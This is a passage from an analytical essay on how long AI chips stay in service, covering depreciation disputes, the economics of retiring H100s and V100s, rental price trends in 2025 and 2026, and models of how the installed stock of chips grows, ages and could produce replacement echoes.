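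Chips stop being used to train frontier models well before they leave service. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if, when it came out, it was among the ten models that had used the most training computation. The median was 3.9 years for five designs starting with the V100, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven older designs. Epoch AI thinks the later designs are a better guide because they date from the period of large industrial training runs. Each was used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older designs.

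Those figures measure how long a chip design is used for frontier training, which can differ from how long an individual chip stays in service. Someone who bought an A100 three years after its release could have used it for frontier training for only a year or two, then used it to serve customers for many more. The measured lifespans are also slightly too long because the publication date comes weeks or months after training ends.

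Another choice in the analysis may make the estimates too short. Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still use it for another. The cut-off is reasonable, since 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern design were shorter. But dropping designs that are still in use discards censored cases, a problem the Kaplan–Meier method avoids. The exclusion removed two of the 14 designs, and with only five modern designs left, one or two long periods of use could move the median noticeably.

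Estimates of how long AI chips stay in service can depend on which AI models are counted. When Epoch AI counted all notable models instead of only frontier ones, the longest service life rose to 6.5 years, but the median fell to 2.1 years. The wider count includes unpopular chips that developers used briefly and abandoned.

### The dispute over accounting lives

Investors argue about chip lives because a longer accounting life makes profits look higher for a few years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020 and its rivals followed, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft all settling on six years by 2023. Meta now uses 5.5 years. Among smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. These are headline figures, and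 a company can apply different lives to different equipment.

Amazon first lengthened its estimate of how long servers last before the surge in AI spending, after finding that ordinary servers could earn money for longer than three years. The longer estimates were later applied to AI chips, though critics doubt that those chips stay useful that long.

Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, makes that case from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where he directs a policy clinic. He argues that AI chips remain useful for one to three years. As an example, he takes Microsoft's annual AI infrastructure spending of about $80 billion and supposes that half of it buys computing hardware. Spread over three years, the $40 billion would cost about $13 billion a year, while over six years it would cost roughly half that. In general,

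yearly understatement = purchase cost × (1 ÷ true life − 1 ÷ accounting life)

If the hardware lasted only three years, Microsoft would still have to record the remaining $20 billion, either when it scrapped the equipment or as continuing expenses for machines it no longer used. Kshirsagar worries about competition in the meantime. He thinks low reported costs could help large companies and their partners offer cheap AI services while business customers are choosing suppliers, and that those customers would then find it hard to switch.

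Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, made a larger estimate in November 2025. Ma reported that he expected big technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, an average of $59 billion a year, and that he called the practice a common form of fraud. An annual gap of that size would require about $350 billion of equipment if the equipment lasts three years but is depreciated over six. Kshirsagar put AI infrastructure investment by eight large companies at over $300 billion in 2025 alone, so the gap is plausible if three years is the right life.

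The evidence that chips physically fail this soon is weak. Kshirsagar relies on an unnamed Google architect's estimate that chips in use 60–70% of the time last one or two years, and three at most. If Delta's A100s had an average life of two years and failed at a constant rate, operators would have lost about 317 of the 448 during the study, but they replaced only four. Delta's chips ran cooler and were used less than the ones the architect had in mind, but that seems unlikely to explain an eighty-fold difference. Even the inflated 9% annual failure rate from Llama 3 would imply an average physical life of about 11 years if it stayed constant.

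Kshirsagar's other argument, that chips become obsolete, is harder to dismiss. He points out that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. An owner with limited electricity might replace H100s long before they broke. Whether that would be profitable depends on rental prices, power costs and the price of the new chips, so it can't be determined from failure records.

Alpine Macro's analysts thought fears about depreciation were exaggerated. They argued that better software makes old chips faster, that companies can use large numbers of older chips to answer users' questions, and that China would take any chips it could get. They estimated that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new.

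I put less weight on the software argument than on the other two. If the same improvements also speed up new chips, the A100 remains just as far behind them. Demand for older chips supports longer service lives, and chips resold to China still count in a world total. The analysts acknowledged that some of that trade would go through the black market, which would make those chips hard to count.

SiliconANGLE's analysts describe a similar progression within one company, with chips used to train large models in their first two years, run models for users in the next two, and do less urgent work in years five and six. They expect companies to settle on depreciating chips over about five years, because Nvidia now releases new designs so often. The progression is the analysts' own framework, not a record of how owners used particular chips, and many of the companies they write about sponsor SiliconANGLE's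 broadcasts or buy research from its sister firm.

Both sides could be partly right. If AI chips bring in most of their revenue in the first three years and a little for several years afterwards, spreading their cost evenly over six years would overstate early profits, even though the chips stayed in service for all six.

### Choosing a life for a forecast

A Weibull curve with k above 1 seems to fit this evidence better than a constant rate, because few chips break in their early years and owners appear to withdraw most of them later. A forecaster can fit the curve by choosing the share of chips that survive to two different ages, t₁ and t₂:

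k = ln(ln S(t₂) ÷ ln S(t₁)) ÷ ln(t₂ ÷ t₁)

η = t₂ ÷ (−ln S(t₂))^(1 ÷ k)

Suppose 95% of chips survive for three years and half survive for seven. Then k is about 3.1 and η about 7.9, which gives an average life of about seven years. That means 78% of the batch is still in service after five years and 13% after ten.

The three-year figure has reasonable support from Delta, with some allowance for heavier use and early withdrawals. The seven-year figure is a judgement based mainly on a few cloud closures, and also on chips that companies bought before the AI boom. Most of today's stock is still too young to test it. A forecaster should also try at least five and nine years. With k unchanged, the share of chips surviving for five years would range from 50% to 89%.

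The different measures of a chip's life have different uses in such a forecast.

| Kind of life | What it measures | Evidence | Use in forecasting installed capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical life | Time until a chip fails beyond economical repair | Under 1% of chips replaced a year on Delta | Sets the failure part of the survival curve |
| Frontier-training life | Time from a design's release to its last use in training a frontier model | Median of 3.9 years for modern designs | Shows when chips may move to other work, not when they retire |
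| Cloud offering | Time from a design's launch until one provider stops renting it out | Eight and nine years in two cases | Gives a rough upper limit on time with that provider |
| Accounting life | Period over which the owner spreads the purchase cost | Four to six years | Helps predict reported profits, and should not set the retirement rate |
| Economic life | Time during which a chip earns more than its owner would save by switching it off | Disputed | Helps predict when owners will withdraw working chips |
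| Service life | Time from installation to final withdrawal by any owner | Few direct records; about seven years is a working assumption | The measure to use for retirements |

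## Working out when owners replace chips that still work

Few AI chips break in their early years, so owners retire most chips while they still work. Switching a chip off doesn't recover its purchase price, so the owner should ignore that price and consider what the chip earns, what it costs to run and whether a better chip could take its place.

### With power and space to spare

An owner with room for more chips can install new ones without removing the old. An old chip is then worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run:

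keep the chip while r > u

Here r is the chip's average revenue per hour, counting the hours when nobody rents it, and u is what the owner would save per hour by switching it off, mainly electricity and upkeep.

A chip can lose money in its owner's accounts and still pass this test. Brightman (2026) estimated an H100's yearly profit at different ages in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an article for the investment firm Research Affiliates. He assumed that customers rent the chip 60% of the time. He calculated profit as revenue minus running costs, a fifth of the purchase price as depreciation, and an 8% charge on the part of the price not yet written off. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports that this produced a profit of $36,000 in the second year (a 137% return) and a loss of more than $4,400 in the fourth (a −34% return).

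Those returns imply a purchase price of about $32,500, so fourth-year depreciation is about $6,500 and the charge on capital about $1,000. Switching the chip off would save neither, and excluding both turns the loss into a surplus of about $3,100 over running costs. Brightman agrees that such a chip stays in service. His figure of about three years for the productive life of AI hardware refers to the period in which it also repays its purchase price, which is shorter than its economic life.

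His figures also put a rough limit on running costs. He reports that H100 rents fell below $1 an hour in early 2026. At $1, a chip rented 60% of the time brings in about $5,300 a year. If the surplus is $3,100, that leaves about $2,100 for running costs, or roughly $0.25 for every hour of the year. Electricity is probably about half of that. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of running language models on old and new chips. Their figures imply that electricity for an H100 costs about $0.06 an hour at US prices, or $0.12 if cooling and other equipment double the power use.

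If an H100 costs $0.25 an hour to run, its owner should keep it running until its rent falls below about $0.42 an hour (0.25 ÷ 0.6). Rents have been far higher. In August 2026 an H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a news report citing Silicon Data, a price-data company. At that rent, the chip would earn about $13,600 a year more than it costs to run. Even an A100 with the same running costs would earn a surplus of about $4,900 a year at its December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour.

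### When power is scarce

In a data centre that already uses all the power it can get, an old chip takes electricity that a new one could use. Brightman gives the example of a 50-megawatt site that can't get more power from the grid. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, replacing every old chip doubles the site's computing capacity.

The owner should then compare earnings per kilowatt. Let the subscript 1 stand for the old chip and 2 for the new one, with w the power each draws and c the new chip's capital cost per hour:

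replace once (r₂ − u₂ − c) ÷ w₂ > (r₁ − u₁) ÷ w₁

The new chip's price counts because the owner hasn't paid it yet. If the new chip can't cover its costs, the left side is negative and the owner should keep the old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

The table applies this rule to an H100 and a B200 at August 2026 rents.

| | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent per hour | $3.00 | $5.65 |
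| Average revenue if rented 60% of the time | $1.80 | $3.39 |
| Running cost | $0.25 | $0.35 |
| Capital cost | – | $2.12 |
| Surplus per hour | $1.55 | $0.92 |
| Power drawn by the chip | 0.7 kW | 1.0 kW |
| Hourly surplus per kilowatt | $2.21 | $0.92 |

The B200's rent is the middle of Silicon Data's range of $5.50 to $5.80. Its capital cost is the $75,000 that Cao and colleagues use, one eighth of the list price of a complete server, spread over five years with Brightman's 8% charge. Cao and colleagues' electricity costs imply that a B200 draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so its running cost in the table is higher by the same proportion.

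At these prices the owner is better off keeping the H100, which earns more than twice as much per kilowatt. Replacement would become worthwhile if the H100's rent fell below about $1.50 while the B200's stayed the same. An owner with spare power would keep the H100 running until its rent fell to $0.42, so a power limit can shorten a chip's life considerably.

The result holds at the advertised prices of $3.38 for the H100 and $6.22 for the B200 reported by Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power. It is less certain for an owner who buys the B200 cheaply. If a B200 cost $37,000, Epoch AI's estimate for the chip, and customers always rented both chips, the B200 would earn $4.25 per kilowatt and the H100 $3.93. A buyer would also need a server, so the true cost probably lies between the two prices.

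Some owners can also charge much more for new chips than for older ones. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that in late 2026 SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for Blackwell chips and about $5 for H200s. If the Blackwell chips cost the same as the B200 in the table and the H200s cost the same to run as an H100, Blackwell would earn slightly more per kilowatt than the H200s at $11 an hour.

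At the rents in the table, a B200 earns about 30% more per kilowatt than an H100, but its capital cost more than cancels the difference. This weakens an argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar's follow-up to his earlier article on depreciation. He argues that a provider short of power could replace old chips with new ones that earn several times the revenue per kilowatt. His argument would be stronger if rents fell much faster for old chips than for new ones.

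Being able to sell an old chip gives its owner another reason to replace it. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500. If its owner expects that price to fall by $4,000 over the next year, keeping the chip costs $4,000 in lost value and about $1,500 in interest. This lowers the chip's surplus to about $1.30 per kilowatt, which is still above the B200's $0.92 but much closer to it. If the owner did sell, the buyer would probably keep running the chip.

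### What rents did in 2025 and 2026

According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry before late 2025 expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents had already fallen far from their 2024 peak, but they rose in 2026. The table combines several measures, including SemiAnalysis's contract prices, taken from 2ooks' summary of the same title (2026), and two October measures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

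| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 peak | Near $8 | Observed rates | Brightman |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | 2ooks |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data | Princeton CITP |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data | 世界新聞網 |
| About March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | 2ooks |
| August 2026 | Nearly $3 | Silicon Data | 世界新聞網 |
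| August 2026 | $3.38 | Advertised, median | Akash Network |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised, median | EconoTimes |

The two October figures differ by $0.79, so the levels aren't directly comparable. But the one-year contracts and Silicon Data's figures both rose, by 38% and roughly 50%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reports increases, citing an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents rose 35% and H200 rents 160% between January and October 2026. Rents for the six-year-old A100 rose too. Each chip model's rent was 9% to 143% higher than it would have been if it had declined in a straight line over a six-year life.

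Brightman's fourth-year loss on the H100 becomes a profit of about $4,700 if the rent is $2.74 an hour and his other assumptions stay the same. He used a spot price, which applies to short-term rentals, but notes that rental indexes were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. His second-year profit looks unusually high, since it requires a rent of nearly $9 an hour, above even the peak he reports. The fall in his profits as the chip ages therefore mostly reflects rents dropping from shortage levels to an unusually low spot price. A chip bought in another year could earn very different profits at the same ages.

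The rents fit Mark Zuckerberg's remark in October 2026, quoted by Feeley, that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Zuckerberg has an interest in saying so because Meta owns a large fleet. Meta doesn't sell its old chips, so he was probably describing their usefulness to the company, not their resale price.

Scarcity lengthens the economic life of old chips by raising what they earn. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open by August or September 2026, so anyone who needed computing power sooner had to compete for existing chips. A shortage of electricity encourages the owner of a full data centre to replace old chips, but it also limits new capacity across the industry, which keeps rents high. At the August rents, the second effect was strong enough to keep the H100 in service.

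A glut would push out old chips more gradually. If all the August rents halved, a B200 would no longer cover its capital cost, so owners would stop buying B200s, but an H100 would still earn more than it cost to run. The threat to old chips comes from new ones that owners have already bought. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so its running costs for one H100's work are about $0.14 an hour. If competition pushed average revenue for that work below $0.25 an hour, owners would switch off H100s and keep B200s running.

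*Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, because more power-efficient machines kept arriving, although their owners depreciated them over five years. The comparison with AI chips is weak at present, because electricity costs only a small part of the rent they earn. It would be stronger if rents fell a lot.

By late 2026 there were some signs that rents were easing. Sen reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by 20–35% for smaller customers. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract prices for the newest Blackwell chips fell 10% in November. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out such chips, said that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected clusters. Even after a 35% cut, an H100's rent would be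 several times its running cost, so rents would have to fall much further to cause many retirements at sites with spare power.

### Second users and second owners

An owner can keep a chip and move it from training to inference, or rent it to a new customer when a contract ends. Sen reports that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and that SpaceX was looking for new tenants. If SpaceX rents those chips out again, they will all stay in the installed base.

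*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that most chips will have this kind of second life, because owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have installed it. When a contract ends, the owner chooses between accepting a low rent and leaving a powered rack idle, which is the choice that the rule for spare power describes. Three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, also have loan agreements that forbid them from selling their servers in the ordinary course of business.

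Kshirsagar doubts that demand from later users can justify five- or six-year accounting lives for chips. He was answering an Nvidia spokesperson who had pointed to the market for older chips. He argues that this defence works only if there are enough buyers for old chips, new supply arrives no faster than those buyers can absorb it, and rents show strong demand. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so the companies able to buy used chips are largely the ones trying to sell them.

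His evidence included H100 rents of $2.10 an hour, which he saw in December 2025 as little more than operating costs. Rents then rose, even as owners installed more chips. His claim also looks too strong for December if running costs were anywhere near $0.25 an hour, though they would be higher for a company that rents its data-centre space. His point about the small pool of buyers still stands, and it matters most to an owner who goes bankrupt and has to sell thousands of chips at once.

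Demand for open-weight models may sustain demand for older chips because customers can run those models on any hardware they rent. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues this and estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on chip rents, so it has a commercial interest in an active rental market.

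Rental contracts and prices in China suggest that some users expect H100s to stay in service for years. SMM's market report *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) describes four- to five-year H100 contracts from August 2026, which run until 2030 or 2031. In SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, one seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month. A buyer would need 40 months of that rent to recover the price, before paying for electricity. One asking price is weak evidence, but the contracts support a service life of seven years or more for H100s installed in 2023.

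Chinese demand also gives sellers elsewhere a reason to export chips, legally or illegally. IntuitionLabs, citing press reports, says that Chinese black-market prices for Nvidia chips under US export restrictions more than doubled between January and June 2026.

### Running a modern model on discarded chips

Cao and colleagues tested how useful very old chips can be by building a cluster, DumpsterCluster, from 128 used V100s and other second-hand parts and running it for a year. They paid about $200 for each V100 in 2024. By March 2026, similar ones sold for about $60 in bulk, and the whole cluster would have cost about $22,000 to build, less than a third of the price of one B200 with its share of a server.

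They also fitted a curve to resale prices:

P(t) = P₀ × exp(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, τ (tau) is the timescale, and β (beta) sets how the rate of decline changes. The V100 has P₀ = $10,000, τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43. The 40-gigabyte A100 has P₀ = $12,000, τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. Since β is above 1 for both chips, their prices fall by a growing percentage each month. The A100's price had dropped to $1,900 by March 2026.

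The curve fits the collected listings almost perfectly but predicts other prices poorly. It gives about $715 for a V100 in May 2024, when the researchers bought theirs for $215. Extended forward, it puts the A100 at about $280 in March 2027 and $10 a year later. A $10 price seems implausible for a chip whose rental price was rising in 2026. The curve is a poor basis for predicting retirements, particularly since the price of a loose chip leaves out the server, power and cooling it needs to run.

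The cluster's hardest job was running Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model doesn't fit in a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers divided its layers among as many as 80 chips. Each chip handled its part and passed the result to the next, while the servers' ordinary processors managed the transfers so that the V100s could keep computing. The 128 V100s produced about 1,500 tokens a second, compared with nearly 20,000 from eight H100s.

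| Llama 70B at US electricity prices | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Chips and electricity over three years, per million tokens | $0.26 | $0.07 | $0.09 | $0.18 |

The comparison favours the used chips, because it counts a complete server for the B200 but only the chips for the others. Even so, the V100s were the most expensive choice for this model. They were the cheapest with an 8-billion-parameter model, so whether an old chip is worth keeping can depend on the size of the model.

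One provider charged $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, more than four times the V100s' electricity cost. An owner with spare power could therefore run the V100s profitably if enough customers accepted the slower service. An owner short of power would do better to replace them, because they use roughly 30 times as much electricity per token as H100s. Reliability was less of a problem, since only one of the 128 V100s failed during the year, though the researchers had tested the chips beforehand and rejected weak ones.

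### From old chips to waste

A chip becomes waste only when no owner wants to run it, so estimates of AI server waste depend heavily on the assumed service life. Cao and colleagues report that Nvidia shipped more than three million chips to data centres in 2023, and they expect data centres to phase out many of their chips after about three years. If three million chips left service at that age, and each chip's share of its server weighed 15 kilograms, the result would be roughly 45,000 tonnes of waste around 2026. If the chips stayed in use for seven years, that waste would appear around 2030.

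The assumed life has an even larger effect on cumulative waste while sales are growing. If equipment lasted three years, everything sold through 2027 would be waste by the end of 2030, compared with only what was sold through 2023 if it lasted seven. If the number of chips sold doubled every year, cumulative waste would be 16 times larger with the three-year life.

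## Calculating how the installed base grows, ages and levels off

When purchases triple every year, a forecaster can get the service life of chips badly wrong and still estimate the installed base fairly well. Once purchases level off, the same mistake can make the estimate several times too large or too small.

### Steady growth

Suppose inflow I grows at a continuous rate g, and owners retire chips at a constant rate δ. The installed base K then changes each year by

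change in K = I − δ × K

After a few years of steady growth, K grows at the same rate as inflow, so its yearly change is also g × K. Setting the two expressions equal gives

K = I ÷ (g + δ)

Here I is the current yearly rate of inflow. If the stock starts above or below I ÷ (g + δ), the ratio of stock to inflow moves towards 1 ÷ (g + δ). With g = 1.10 and δ = 0.1, the gap shrinks by about 70% each year.

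The same reasoning gives the age of the stock. Each older vintage is smaller than the next because owners bought fewer chips then and have since retired more of them. Its size therefore falls with age at the combined rate g + δ, and the results are

mean age = 1 ÷ (g + δ)

replacement share = δ ÷ (g + δ)

If inflow triples each year and the retirement rate δ is 0.1, the stock equals 0.83 years' worth of inflow at the current rate. Tripling δ to 0.3 lowers the stock by only 14%, to 0.71 years' worth. At the more recent pace of 2.5-fold growth a year, the same change in δ would lower it by 16%.

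These are continuous rates, so retiring 30% of the opening stock each year corresponds to a δ of 0.36. In the yearly balance equation, chips bought during a year can't retire until the next year. If inflow triples yearly, raising the share retired from 10% to 30% cuts the stock in this equation by 9%.

With 3.3-fold yearly growth and no retirements, the formula for mean age gives 0.84 years, close to the capacity-weighted 0.8 years calculated earlier from Epoch AI's sales table. Epoch AI says that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If the stock tripled every year, their share would be 89%.

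### When purchases stop growing

If inflow stays constant, g is zero and the stock levels off at

K = I ÷ δ

The stock levels off at 10 years' worth of inflow when δ = 0.1 and at 3.3 years' worth when δ = 0.3. At that point, every new chip replaces a retired one.

The stock takes years to level off, however. In the table, inflow triples every year until year 0 and then stays constant. The stock is measured in years' worth of inflow.

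| Years after growth stops | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 | Reduction from the higher δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 18% |
| 3 | 3.21 | 2.27 | 29% |
| 5 | 4.44 | 2.75 | 38% |
| 10 | 6.63 | 3.20 | 52% |
| Plateau | 10.00 | 3.33 | 67% |

The stock also keeps growing long after purchases level off. It doubles in the first year after they do, at either retirement rate. If purchases level off in 2027, a forecast of the stock in 2030 therefore requires a reasonable estimate of service life, but an error in that estimate would distort the forecast less than half as much as it would once the stock itself had levelled off.

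### Fixed lives

With a fixed life of L years, the stock contains only the purchases of the last L years:

K = I × (1 − e^(−g × L)) ÷ g

With a fixed life of L years, retirements equal the inflow from L years ago, so the replacement share is e^(−g × L). Epoch AI's documentation puts a typical chip's likely lifespan at three to six years. The table includes fixed lives of four and six years alongside the two constant rates. Stocks are again measured in years' worth of inflow.

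| Assumption | Stock while inflow triples yearly | Mean age | Replacement share | Stock on the plateau | Mean age on the plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 years | 8% | 10.0 | 10.0 years |
| δ = 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 years | 21% | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
| Four-year life | 0.90 | 0.86 years | 1.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 years |
| Six-year life | 0.91 | 0.90 years | 0.1% | 6.0 | 3.0 years |

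Shortening the life from six years to four reduces the stock by about 1% during rapid growth and by a third on the plateau.

While purchases are growing, the shape of the survival curve can matter more than the average life. A constant retirement rate δ of 0.25 also gives an average life of four years, but the stock is 0.74 years' worth of inflow, 18% less than with a fixed four-year life, because the constant rate retires some young chips too early. Once the stock levels off, the shape makes no difference, because the stock equals the yearly inflow multiplied by the average life.

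For the next few years, then, a forecaster should worry more about how many chips fail or sit unused in their first two years than about whether the rest last four years or six.

### Replacement echoes

If every machine lasts L years, a surge of purchases leads to a surge of retirements L years later and, if owners replace what they retire, a second surge of purchases. Economists call this a replacement echo. Boucekkine, Germain and Licandro studied it in *Replacement Echoes in the Vintage Capital Growth Model* (1997), assuming that newer machines are more productive and that owners choose when to scrap old ones. Even if machines don't wear out, an echo can occur if those of the same vintage become obsolete at about the same time.

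The AI purchases of 2024 to 2027 could produce a very large echo. Owners bought about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts cumulative sales at 20.2 million by the end of 2025, which implies purchases of about 13 million that year. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 33 million in 2026 and 81 million in 2027.

Nvidia's order book partly supports this scenario, at least up to 2026. In *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia expected half a trillion dollars of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025 and 2026. If a fifth of that is for networking, the rest would buy roughly 24 million H100-equivalents at the B300's price, and more if Rubin chips offer more computing power per dollar. In the scenario, Nvidia would sell about 27 million if it had 60% of the market.

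The table shows when the chips bought in those four years would retire, in millions of H100-equivalents. The gradual case uses the Weibull curve suggested earlier, with an average life of about seven years.

| Year | Four-year life | Six-year life | Gradual retirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2029 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 2030 | 33 | 5 | 7 |
| 2031 | 81 | 13 | 11 |
| 2032 | 0 | 33 | 15 |
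| 2033 | 0 | 81 | 18 |
| 2034 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 2035 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Gradual retirement still produces an echo, but its peak is less than a quarter as high and lasts several years. A constant retirement rate δ produces no delayed peak, because each batch loses the most chips in its first year, so forecasters who use a single δ will miss echoes.

The effect of an echo on the stock depends on purchases after 2027. If they stay at 81 million H100-equivalents a year, a four-year life gives a plateau of about 325 million at the end of 2030, and a six-year life gives 488 million two years later. If owners instead only replace what they retire, then with a four-year life, purchases from chip makers would fall 94%, from 81 million in 2027 to 5 million in 2028, and climb back to 81 million by 2031, even though the number of H100-equivalents in service would barely change.

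The echo in spending should be much smaller than the echo in computing capacity. Venkat Somala estimated that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, replacing the capacity bought in 2027 would cost about a fifth as much in 2031, and a tenth or less in 2033. Owners may also spread out their replacements or buy extra capacity because it has become cheap. A sharp echo in both chips and spending therefore seems unlikely unless a whole generation loses its economic value quickly.

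### How older Nvidia chips lose their share

Epoch AI's history of Nvidia's chips shows how quickly growth can shrink a generation's share of the installed base, even if none of its chips are retired. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, provided 82% of the capacity of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips in the second quarter of 2023 and 21% by the end of 2024. Over that period, Ampere's own capacity fell by only about 7%, while the total more than tripled. If no Ampere chips had been retired, their share would still have dropped to 22%.

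Epoch AI found that older generations fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. This mostly reflects sales, because customers were still buying the older generation for most of those four years. The total grew 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace half the stock is less than ten months old if nothing retires. Ampere's capacity stopped growing around the second quarter of 2023, and its share fell below half three quarters later.

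Hopper lost its majority even faster, about three years after its first sales. Its share of Nvidia capacity sold since 2022 fell from 54% at the end of June 2025 to 43% at the end of September, according to Epoch AI's sales table, which does not subtract retired chips.

None of this tests how long chips last. In the longer history, Epoch AI removes chips when it knows that a data centre has replaced them, but it mostly assumes that chip lifetimes vary around an average of five years. It chose five as a midpoint between failure studies suggesting three years and nine. When it tried averages of three and nine years instead, growth stayed at 2.3-fold a year, and the three-year average gave three-quarters of the total capacity that the nine-year average did, after rounding. The growth formula predicts that shortening the average from nine years to three would reduce capacity by about 19%, so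 the two results are compatible.

Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for second-hand chips, which it could count twice if they reappear in a new data centre. If owners keep chips for three years before selling them, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total, because the stock has grown twelvefold in that time.

Comments by Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, also suggest that few of the company's sales were replacements. In December 2025, analyst Timothy Arcuri asked her whether almost all of Nvidia's shipments were adding to the installed base. She agreed that most of the base was still in place and said that most of the sales were for new sites, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amkor, Arista @ UBS Tech Conference*, a newsletter post that quotes the exchange. Stocktwits' *Nvidia CFO Pushes Back On AI Bubble Fears, Highlights Growth* (2025) wrongly attributes Arcuri's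 phrase "almost all" to Kress.

With purchases growing 2.5-fold a year, the replacement share would be about 10% if δ were 0.1 and 25% if δ were 0.3. Kress's answer fits the lower rate better, though "most" could describe either. It is also consistent with a chip life of either four or six years, since both give a replacement share below 3%. Nvidia also has an interest in describing its sales as growth. About two weeks earlier, the company said that its whole installed base, including Ampere chips, was fully utilised (Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). That is evidence of demand for old chips, but it doesn't show how many were left.

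The newsletter's author expects power shortages to be one possible cause of a replacement cycle. Service life also matters sooner when the stock is measured in power, because power can grow more slowly than computing capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2025 that the company expected to double its overall capacity, measured in gigawatts, by the end of 2027. Doubling over that period is a growth rate of about 0.32 a year. If the hardware using this power grew at the same rate, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the stock by 32%, more than twice the reduction in the tripling example.

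### Testing the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a forecast of the world's computing stock. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected it to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He calculated growth of about 2.2-fold a year by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production, which he thought shortages of advanced packaging and fast memory would limit.

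The table compares his stock with Epoch AI's sales figures, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, uses the same delay to estimate that 16 million were running at the end of 2025.

| Date | Dean's forecast or estimate | Sold | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
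| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Mid-2026 | 27 | 32 | 25 |

Dean gave no mid-2026 figure, so the 27 million assumes growth at a constant percentage rate between his year-end forecasts of 18 and 40 million. The other mid-2026 figures are also rough because they use the earlier estimate of 32 million sold.

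The definitions are more similar than they first appear. Dean rates chips by operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which for most chips gives the same rating relative to an H100 as Epoch AI's 8-bit measure. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Chips that Epoch AI rates below that level account for about 0.9 million of the 9.6 million sold by March 2025, and the later correction to Amazon's figures removes another 0.3 million. That leaves about 8.4 million, but the sales table omits chips sold before 2022 and several makers' sales before 2024. Including those sales would raise the total.

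Dean's starting point was about right for chips sold, but probably too high for chips running. He estimated that Nvidia produced 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's table. His estimate for the end of 2023 is much higher than the table's total, but most of the gap comes from other makers and earlier years, for which the table has less data.

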